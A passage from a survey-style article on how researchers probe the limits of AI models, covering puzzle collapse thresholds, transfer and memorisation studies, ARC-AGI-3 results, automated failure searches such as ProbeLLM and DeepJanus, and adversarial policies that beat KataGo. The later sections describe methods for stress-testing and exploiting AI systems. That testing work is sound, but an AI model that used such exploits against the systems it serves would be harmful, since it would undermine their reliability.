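To test the formula, Raju and Netrapalli gave three models a ten-disk tower and a simple rule for finding each move, and asked for the first c moves. They labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the formula matched the curve well. The match only indirectly supports their explanation, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines.

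Changing the prompt provides better evidence. If the difficulty is attending to the right digit among many similar ones, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which attaches a different power of x to each digit. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one.

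### Failures at particular moves

Errors can also cluster at a few moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on the larger boards they got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

Asking several times and taking the most common answer corrects occasional slips. It cannot correct a move that the model usually gets wrong. The effect on GPT-5.2, at a low setting for reasoning effort, was striking:

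| Checkers of each colour | Fewest moves | Solved with one answer per move | Solved with voting | Solved with voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but almost always solved it with 16. A tester who stopped at the first complete failure would place the boundary at 15 and miss the success at the next size. The number of moves cannot explain the failure at 15, because the puzzle with 16 needs more moves. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so their difficulty does not come from the puzzle alone.

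The last column shows the researchers' remedy. When the model's answers for a single move disagreed, they asked it for eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and took a vote among those answers. GPT-5.2 often got a hard move right when it started from an earlier position.

### Newer models with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the models in the puzzle studies but older than the strongest models of late 2026. The task is to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is on or off for each row of data, and the row's result is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows. It must remove the effect of the known terms from each result, then work out which three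 of 12 variables make up the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

The size parameter is g, the number of known terms. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol without code | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
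| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four further attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol with code ended in server errors.

The known terms in the prompt were always correct, so no mistake could carry over from an earlier answer. But with 127 known terms, a single answer still takes roughly 2,000 small calculations, because about half the terms matter in each of the 32 rows. Without code, the model has to do all of these in its own reasoning, where errors can accumulate, while with code it only has to describe the calculation correctly once.

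The models had to run the program as well as write it. In a further test, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then asked for the next step without letting them run any. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, even though the working program was still in the conversation.

A model's failure on large puzzles without code is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with code, at least on tasks that a program can solve. Many long tasks, such as checking a contract clause by clause, can't be done by a program, and these experiments don't show how far models can get with them.

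### What a collapse threshold measures

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) estimated collapse thresholds for nine puzzles, each with about five or six levels of difficulty. They tested six models without tools and defined the threshold as the level where success falls most steeply. Averaged over all puzzles, the steepest fall came between levels 3 and 4.

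The thresholds varied widely. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while most of the other models failed from level 3. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most scrambled Rubik's Cube, yet it collapsed early on several other puzzles, so a model's threshold on one puzzle poorly predicts its threshold on another. Although the levels were meant to be comparable across puzzles, four of the six models failed level 1 of Sudoku, while all six solved level 3 of the Rubik's Cube. Utsho and colleagues caution that a collapse does not mean that a model has stopped reasoning.

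Their definition also makes the threshold depend on how the tester measures size. With a constant error rate ε per move, success on the Tower of Hanoi falls most steeply at about

N = log₂(1/ε)

disks. That is 6.6 disks for a 1% error rate and 10 disks for 0.1%, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors gains little more than three disks. If the tester plots the same results against the number of moves, success falls most steeply at the very first move, and the curve has no later threshold at all.

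Anyone deciding how large a job to give a system needs to know the largest size at which it still succeeds often enough, rather than the threshold. With a 0.1% error rate, the threshold is at ten disks, where the model fails nearly two times in three. Someone who needs it to succeed 95% of the time would have to stop at five disks.

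## Tests of whether a skill carries over to related or unfamiliar tasks

When a finished system fails on a changed task, the tester rarely knows whether it never learned the skill or learned it too narrowly. Transfer experiments address this by controlling the training. Researchers train an existing model further on one narrow kind of task (*fine-tuning*), then test it on tasks that differ increasingly from that kind.

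They also have to test the model before the extra training, because it may already be able to do some of the distant tasks. If A₀(d) and A₁(d) are its accuracies at distance d before and after training, the gain is

G(d) = A₁(d) − A₀(d).

G(0) is the gain on new problems of the trained kind, and shows whether the training worked. If G stays close to G(0) as the distance d from those problems grows, the skill carries over. If G falls to zero, the training helped only on similar problems, and if G turns negative, the training made the model worse at the more distant ones. Distance has no natural unit, so researchers usually pick a few steps that they can describe, such as adding one more character to a puzzle.

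### Logic puzzles that a model partly memorised

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves." A knight would not call himself a knave, so Ben must be a knave. His statement is therefore false, so at least one of them is a knight, and it must be Ann.

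Suppose Ben says "At least one of us is a knave" instead. If Ben were a knave, this would be true, and knaves never tell the truth. So Ben is a knight and Ann is the knave. Changing a few words has reversed the answer, though the method of solution is the same.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on puzzles with two to eight characters, usually 1,000 puzzles of one size at a time. They trained some versions on only questions and answers, and others on the reasoning steps as well. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles at several sizes. The researchers then made slight changes to those puzzles, altering either what a character says or only the names or the order of the statements.

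Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after the change, the ratio is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In other words, the model solves 36% of the puzzles only in their original form. A low score is good news only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also has nothing to lose.

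On training puzzles with eight characters, the score reached about 0.5. Ordinary unreliability can't explain a score this high, because a model that solved each version of a puzzle independently with probability p would score p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 0.25. Among the puzzles they had solved, the models also failed changed versions of training puzzles more often than changed versions of new ones, which is what memorisation would produce.

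Accuracy dropped almost to zero when the researchers redefined knights as liars. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model may be able to apply the method but still use the usual meaning of "knight", much as GPT-4 used base-10 arithmetic when asked to work in base 9.

Yet the same models improved on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A random guess would be right once in 256 tries, and there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so neither guessing nor remembered answers can account for the improvement.

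Both findings can hold because the memorisation score and the number of reliably solved puzzles can rise together. These invented figures follow the pattern that Xie and colleagues observed:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles solved, of 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Still solved after a small change | 10 | 50 |
| Share of solved puzzles that fail after the change | 75% | 50% |
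| Memorisation score | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The late model has memorised more puzzles, but it can also solve five times as many even after they are changed. A tester who saw only the 50 failures might conclude that the model had merely memorised answers.

It is hard to predict which puzzles will survive. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate the puzzles that survived from those that didn't, using the wording of the puzzles and of the model's replies. Given one puzzle from each group, the classifiers could tell which was which 63% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a map of the model's failures on these puzzles would be rough.

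In another test, Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, but GPT-4o mini did not. Each answer had at least one character's identity reversed, and Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama learned from the identities that were still right. But if every number of reversals was equally likely, more than half of the identities were wrong on average, so part of Llama's gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

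### Harder cases, combined skills and new approaches

Adding characters is only one way to move away from the training puzzles. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested three, using mathematics problems that a program generates from templates:

- **A harder case of a known kind.** The model trains on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon. The test asks the same about a twelve-sided figure.
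- **A combination of known skills.** The model trains on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, on finding the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
- **A problem that needs a new approach.** The model trains on questions such as how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Listing the cases with three, two and one c gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases becomes unmanageable, but subtraction is easy. There are 3ⁿ strings of three letters, and only three of them need n copies of one letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

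The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each type of test. The gains in percentage points varied widely:

| Type of test | Problems | Gain on the trained kind | Gain on the test kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder cases | Geometry | +31 | +8 |
| New approach | Rank of a matrix | +56 | −30 |

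For logic puzzles, the gain on harder cases was 87% as large as the gain on the kind used in training, but for geometry it was only 26% as large. Training on the four easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems did not improve accuracy on the fifth level, which stayed at 3%.

Combining skills was harder for the model. After training, it often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but most combinations improved by only about 6 points or not at all. Scores on polynomial divisors did not improve. Two pairs of skills gained more, 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one. How well a skill carries over therefore depends on which skill it is combined with. A combined problem can also be harder than its parts for a person, so not all of the shortfall is a failure of transfer.

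On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The exception was matrix rank, where the model already solved 70% of the test problems before training. Training on the usual method lowered that accuracy by 30 points, and Sun and colleagues think it reinforced an approach that did not suit the new problems. A company that fine-tunes a model for one task should therefore retest it on neighbouring tasks it could do before.

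These results come from a small model after brief training, so they are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no familiar method had solved.

### From mathematics to other fields

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested whether gains from training on mathematics carry over to other tasks. It compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. The other was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

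The model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the model trained by imitation in mathematics and in other areas. Its lead was 17.1 points on a programming benchmark, but only 1.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On tasks that need little reasoning, the models trained by imitation stagnated or got worse, while the model trained with reinforcement learning improved on nearly every benchmark.

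The difference between programming and science is plausible, because programs and mathematical solutions both proceed in exact steps, while a science question may depend on a fact that no mathematics problem teaches. Imitation may do harm because the model has to match someone else's wording throughout, which changes parts of the model that other tasks rely on. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already writes, so it may disturb those parts less. It can still lower performance, since the drop on matrix-rank problems also came from reinforcement learning.

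These gains look more encouraging than OMEGA's, where practising two skills barely helped models combine them. But the studies differ in model size and in the number and variety of problems, and any of these could explain the difference in results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that comparing more models and fields can reconcile such seemingly contradictory findings. It trains models from the Qwen and Google Gemma families on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trains one version of Qwen on 5,000 programming problems as well. Comparing the two versions of Qwen shows how mathematics training alone affects programming and how much programming practice adds.

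### Games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made of games meant to be new to everyone, whereas all of the experiments above begin with a task that the researchers teach. In the foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

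The 135 games rely on ideas such as objects, symmetry and simple physics, and contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Later levels build on what a player learned in earlier ones, so each game also tests transfer on a small scale.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the middle number of actions among the people who finished it. A system that takes a actions receives

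min(1.15, h/a)²

for the level, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%.

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Matching the baseline on only the first level of every game would have given 6.7%, so the models could barely play the games. The foundation contrasted this with humans solving 100% of the games, but that figure means only that at least one person finished each game. On the models' scale, anyone who gave up or took more actions than the baseline would score below 100%.

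ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs to find out what went wrong. Coding agents compared each model's written reasoning with a known winning strategy, and a person checked the findings. The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never used them together to copy the target picture.

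Models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Pong and Frogger. In one game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 acted as if it were playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Models similarly carried over solutions to altered competition problems, but here only the game's appearance was familiar.

Success on one level could also mislead a model about the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets until the run failed.

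The analysis gives examples but does not show how often a wrong comparison caused a failure. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes a passage in which GPT-5.5 wrote only that the game "could be more like 'Breakout'". Considering a familiar game is sensible as long as the player then tests the idea and drops it if it fails. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a special mode designed to draw out its interpretation of each game, which may have encouraged such comparisons.

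### How quickly the scores changed

The models that failed in these ways date from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard *harness*, the software that passes the game to a model and carries out its moves. With a different harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

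The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The newest scores show how much this difference matters. The standard scores in this table are from Faisal, and the highest are from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
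|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best systems can therefore learn these games as efficiently as people if they can keep track of what they have already worked out. GPT-6.2 Astra trails Fable 5.2 by 11 points on the standard harness but gets a perfect score with the adapter. Anyone who delegates a long task needs to test the model with the same software it will be used with.

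OpenAI had already made this argument in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history raised its scores. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, accepts general settings available to every user but rejects software made for the benchmark.

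Software made for particular games may not carry over to others. One of the harnesses researchers built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. A developer who had tested only the first of those games would have thought the harness carried over.

Many smaller models still can't play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at finding the rule behind a set of grids does not extend to finding the rules of a game by playing it. Even a perfect score on the games doesn't guarantee success at less tidy work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out.

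### When the training data are unknown

A high score on a seemingly unfamiliar task shows transfer only if the task was new to the model. Companies rarely disclose what they train their models on, so outsiders can't tell how closely a test resembles the training data. The model may have applied a skill to a very different task, or its developers may have trained it on something similar to the test.

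A model's output can suggest that a supposedly unfamiliar task was covered in its training. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 store their puzzle grids as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by their correct numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. ARC Prize Foundation takes this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not stop developers from training on similar ones, because they can generate millions and check the solutions by program.

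ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones, as well as harder. But the benchmark's format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize attributes the model's higher score to better reasoning.

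Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Witness, partly tests whether gains on ARC-AGI-3 carry over to other games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. The pattern does not prove that such training occurred, because a real improvement in reasoning could also help more with some games than with others.

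Fine-tuning experiments only partly solve the problem, because comparing a model before and after training shows what the added examples changed but not what the model had learned earlier. In OMEGA, the model scored 70% before fine-tuning on matrix problems that supposedly needed a new approach, which suggests that the approach was not new to it. Bhatia and Tsiokos avoided this difficulty by training their networks from scratch, but those networks were far smaller than commercial systems.

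Knowing whether a high score came from practice or from transfer matters more for some work than for others. If a company wants a system to process invoices that closely resemble those in the test, the score is useful either way. If next year's invoices will follow new rules, the company needs to know how the system handles rules it has not practised. It can find out by writing its own new cases, keeping them private, and checking whether accuracy holds as the cases differ more from familiar ones.

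## Automated searches for the boundary

People who write their own test cases mostly find the failures they thought to look for. A search program can try thousands of inputs and use each result to choose the next one. Its results depend heavily on how it scores the inputs. A program that collects as many failures as possible finds different inputs from one that searches for the boundary between success and failure.

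### Pairs on either side of the frontier

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, search for the edge of a system's competence by looking for *frontier pairs*. A frontier pair is two similar inputs, one of which the system handles correctly and the other wrongly. Every recognition system has such pairs, because it will fail once the input is distorted enough, so the result of the test depends on where the pairs lie. A program that reads handwritten digits passes if it fails only on a 5 that no person could read either, but failing on a clear 5 shows a real weakness.

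Their tool, DeepJanus, finds frontier pairs by imitating evolution. Each candidate starts as two copies of an input that the system handles correctly, with a small random change to one copy. The tool then keeps changing the candidates and retains those that do best on two objectives. It tries to make the first as large as possible:

f₁ = (distance to the nearest saved pair) − k × (distance between the two members).

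The first term rewards pairs unlike those already found, which spreads the search along the frontier. The second keeps the two members of a pair alike, and k sets the balance. DeepJanus tries to make the other objective as small as possible:

f₂ = e(m₁) × e(m₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

Here e(m) measures how well the system does on member m, and is negative when the system fails. For digits, e(m) is the program's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit.

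Suppose the program gives one version of a 5 a confidence of 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", and gives the other version 0.55 and 0.40. Then e is 0.50 for the first version and 0.15 for the second, and f₂ is their product, 0.075. If a further change shifts the second version's confidences to 0.45 and 0.50, its e becomes −0.05. The product is then negative and f₂ drops to −1, which means the two versions are on opposite sides of the frontier. If the program got both versions wrong, the product would be positive, so the search gains nothing by moving both into the region where the system fails.

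DeepJanus saves a frontier pair if it is far enough from every pair already saved. If it is too close to one of them, the tool keeps whichever of the two has more similar members. The number of saved pairs depends on the minimum distance the tester chooses, so it doesn't measure how often the system fails.

Riccio and Tonella compared two digit-reading programs, one with 99.1% accuracy on ordinary test images and one with 84.3%. From each program's frontier they took 90 images that the program had misread and showed them to people, who read the original digit in 69 of the strong program's images and 82 of the weak program's. Even the strong program therefore failed mostly on legible digits, though the readers were much less sure of them. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in the images they read correctly was 0.46 for the strong program and 1.52 for the weak one. Each image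 had only one reader, who had to name a digit, so a few of the 69 may be lucky guesses.

The results were clearer for a simulated self-driving car that had to stay in its lane. DeepJanus changed the shape of the road, and e was the car's distance from the edge of the lane. A road counted as valid if its tightest bend met American highway guidelines for the car's speed. The researchers trained one version of the steering system on a single winding road and another on a variety of roads. For the first version, 56 of 229 frontier roads were valid, compared with only 1 of 142 for the second. That one road met the guideline by less than half a foot.

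These results depend on how DeepJanus changes the images. It stores a digit as a set of curves and moves the points that define them, so the altered digit still looks like handwriting. Riccio and Tonella also ran an older tool, DLFuzz, that changes individual pixels. Its images looked like blurred, noisy copies of the originals, and their average distance from a clean digit did not distinguish the strong program from the weak one. The same measure did distinguish the programs when applied to DeepJanus's images, though the two averages differed by only about 3%.

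### Searching for failures that recur

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, search for a language model's failures by using a second language model, the *generator*, to write neighbouring questions. Their tool, ProbeLLM, starts from benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong and grows two trees of new questions from them. In the broad tree, the generator receives a sample of earlier questions and has to write one on a different topic. In the local tree, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name.

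The tool uses one formula to choose between the trees and then to choose a branch within the tree. The score of an option v is

E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N / N(v)),

where N(v) is the number of questions asked through that option so far, E(v) is how many of them the model failed, and N is the number asked through the point where the options divide. The first term favours options that have produced many failures, and the second favours options that the search has seldom tried.

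Suppose β is 1 and ProbeLLM has used 20 questions. The local tree has produced 7 failures from 14 questions and the broad tree 2 from 6.

- Local: 7/14 + √(ln 20 / 14) = 0.50 + 0.46 = 0.96
- Broad: 2/6 + √(ln 20 / 6) = 0.33 + 0.71 = 1.04

The next question comes from the broad tree, even though the model has failed fewer of that tree's questions. If the model fails it, the broad tree's score rises to 1.09 and the search stays there. If the model answers correctly, the score falls to 0.95, just below the local tree's new score of 0.97, and the search switches to the local tree. With β at 0.5, the local tree would have been ahead from the start, by 0.73 to 0.69.

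ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer. The generator can run code and search the web to work out that answer, so it can set questions it could not reliably answer unaided. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judges whether the tested model's answer matches the generator's.

The tool also sorts failures into groups to help users predict where else the model will fail. A language model describes each error, and the tool groups failures whose questions and errors are similar. It then picks a few typical failures from each group and a few from its edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. A language model uses these examples to describe what goes wrong. The successes keep the description from becoming too broad. For example, a model that fails to convert dates between calendars might look bad at history in general, unless the examples show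 that it answers other questions about the same events correctly.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-5.2 as the generator. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2's failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 groups, while those that ProbeLLM found formed 10 smaller ones. For the five models where the researchers report it, between 32% and 51% of failures fitted into no group, so much of what the search finds is still a list of separate mistakes.

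### Why a search does not measure everyday errors

Like *Humanity's First Exam*, ProbeLLM starts from questions that models have failed, so its percentages are not everyday error rates. It also asks more questions in areas where it finds more failures, which moves its percentages further from everyday rates. If it asks 80 of its 100 questions in an area where the model fails half of them, it will report an error rate of at least 40%, even if that area makes up only 2% of a user's work.

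Users can still estimate their own error rate by weighting each area's failure rate by that area's share of their work. But they would need a fresh random sample of questions from each area, because the search also favours the questions within an area that produce failures.

The error rate also depends on the generator, the model that writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 54% of the programming questions written by GPT-5.2, 20% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. The differences between tested models are only partly stable across generators, although Huang and colleagues describe them as broadly similar. Averaged over four benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 failed almost equally often on Claude's questions (31% and 32%), but Gemini's failure rate was ten points higher on Llama's (56% and 46%).

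### Items that a model passes half the time

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for items that a model passes on about half of its attempts, rather than for failures. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses these items to measure the model's ability. One version tests whether a model can follow several precise instructions at once, such as describing a park in at most 100 words without using a comma. A short program checks each instruction, so the test needs no reference answer or judge.

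The measurement uses the *Rasch model*, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β (unrelated to the β in ProbeLLM's formula). The chance of passing depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. If ability minus difficulty rises by 1, the odds of passing are multiplied by about 2.7.

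To see why items near 50% are the most useful, suppose a model passes k of N attempts at an item of known difficulty. The logarithm of the probability of this result is, apart from a constant,

k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p).

In the Rasch model, p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of the expression above is therefore k − Np, and its curvature is −Np(1 − p). The stronger the curvature, the more sharply the results single out one value of θ, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly

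1 / √(Np(1 − p)).

The *information* from one attempt is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With 100 attempts, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2 for an item that the model passes half the time and 1.0 for one that it passes 99% of the time. The second is larger because a rise of 0.2 in ability lifts a pass rate of 50% to 55%, but lifts one of 99% only to 99.2%, a change too small to detect in 100 attempts.

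The search gives each item a simpler reward, 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which peaks at the same place:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing | Information per attempt | Search reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.02 |

To build the scale, Wang and colleagues combined 823 simple writing requests with 83 kinds of instruction, with up to three instructions per request. Nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters attempted 500 random combinations 40 times each. The researchers kept the 183 combinations that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. Most of the others were too easy or too hard for all nine models, so they gave little information about the models' abilities.

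A new model first attempts items from this set. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine models, the search writes new items for it. The search adds instructions when the model passes too easily, removes them when the model fails too often, and reuses requests and instructions that have already given pass rates near 50%. The original nine models then attempt the new items, which places those items on the same scale as the original set.

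### How well the scale works

In a trial on the nine models themselves, the search almost always found harder items for stronger models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. It aimed for items that each model would pass 50% of the time, but the average pass rates predicted by the Rasch model ranged from 35% to 56% across the nine. On single items, the actual pass rate typically differed from the prediction by 16 to 29 percentage points, compared with about 8 points expected from chance alone with 40 attempts.

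Instructions are probably hard in more than one way. One model may be good at counting words and bad at avoiding a letter, while another is the reverse, so no single difficulty value fits both. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they left out one of the nine models and recalculated the scale. The order of the items barely changed, but their difficulties typically moved by 0.12, about 3.6 times as much as random variation would explain. However, more complicated relatives of the Rasch model predicted held-out results less accurately than the Rasch model did.

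The whole procedure was tested on five new models. Four scored within the range of the original nine, −1.25 to 0.96. The fifth, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 1.38, so the search generated about 50 more items for it. Including them raised its estimate to 1.76. This change of 0.38 is over ten times the stated standard error of 0.028, so the standard error clearly leaves out much of the uncertainty, such as the effect of which items the model is given. The tested models are also small, and the experiment does not show whether three instructions at a time would be difficult for the strongest models of late 2026.

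As with the puzzles, a user who needs a model to succeed 95% of the time has to stay well short of the boundary. On the Rasch scale, that means items about 3 points easier than the model's ability. The search collects few items in that range, so the user has to trust a part of the curve that has hardly been tested. The Rasch scale also ranks items by how often models fail them, whereas demand scales rank items by what they require.

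Like an average score, a single ability score does not show what a model is bad at. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) sorted test questions into 25 groups by which models failed them, then tried to rank another model's weaknesses across those groups from a small sample of questions. Choosing 25 questions for their information about one overall ability produced a ranking that had no correlation with the true one. With 50 questions chosen this way, the correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.81 for a sample that covered every group. With 500 questions, this method did better than the sample that covered every group, at 0.94 against 0.82, because it now included enough questions from each group.

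### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponent

Some searches look for any way to make a system fail, without trying to locate the boundary. The best-known case is from the board game Go, in which players surround and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up what KataGo would do in any position. It learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo but not at playing Go in general.

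The first opponent got KataGo to end the game too early, which a simple rule prevented. The researchers then trained another opponent against the corrected program. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than any human. Yet amateurs could beat the new opponent. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

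KataGo did better when it examined more positions per move, but even at ten million it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The weakness was not unique to KataGo, since one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat another program, Leela Zero.

To study the cause, Wang and colleagues compared a position with a ring to one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. KataGo's internal activity was similar for both in the earlier layers of its network but differed sharply in a few places in a later layer. Training on ring positions changed the activity in the same places. Changing only one stone let the researchers link the failure to one feature, much as a frontier pair does.

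KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The existing opponent then won almost no games. After further training, that opponent won 47% of games against the improved program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

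- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers had continued this training. A new opponent won 91% of games against the version from December 2023 by a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Another opponent beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games by capturing rings, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an opponent and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the opponents from earlier rounds, but a newly trained opponent won 81% of games against it, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.
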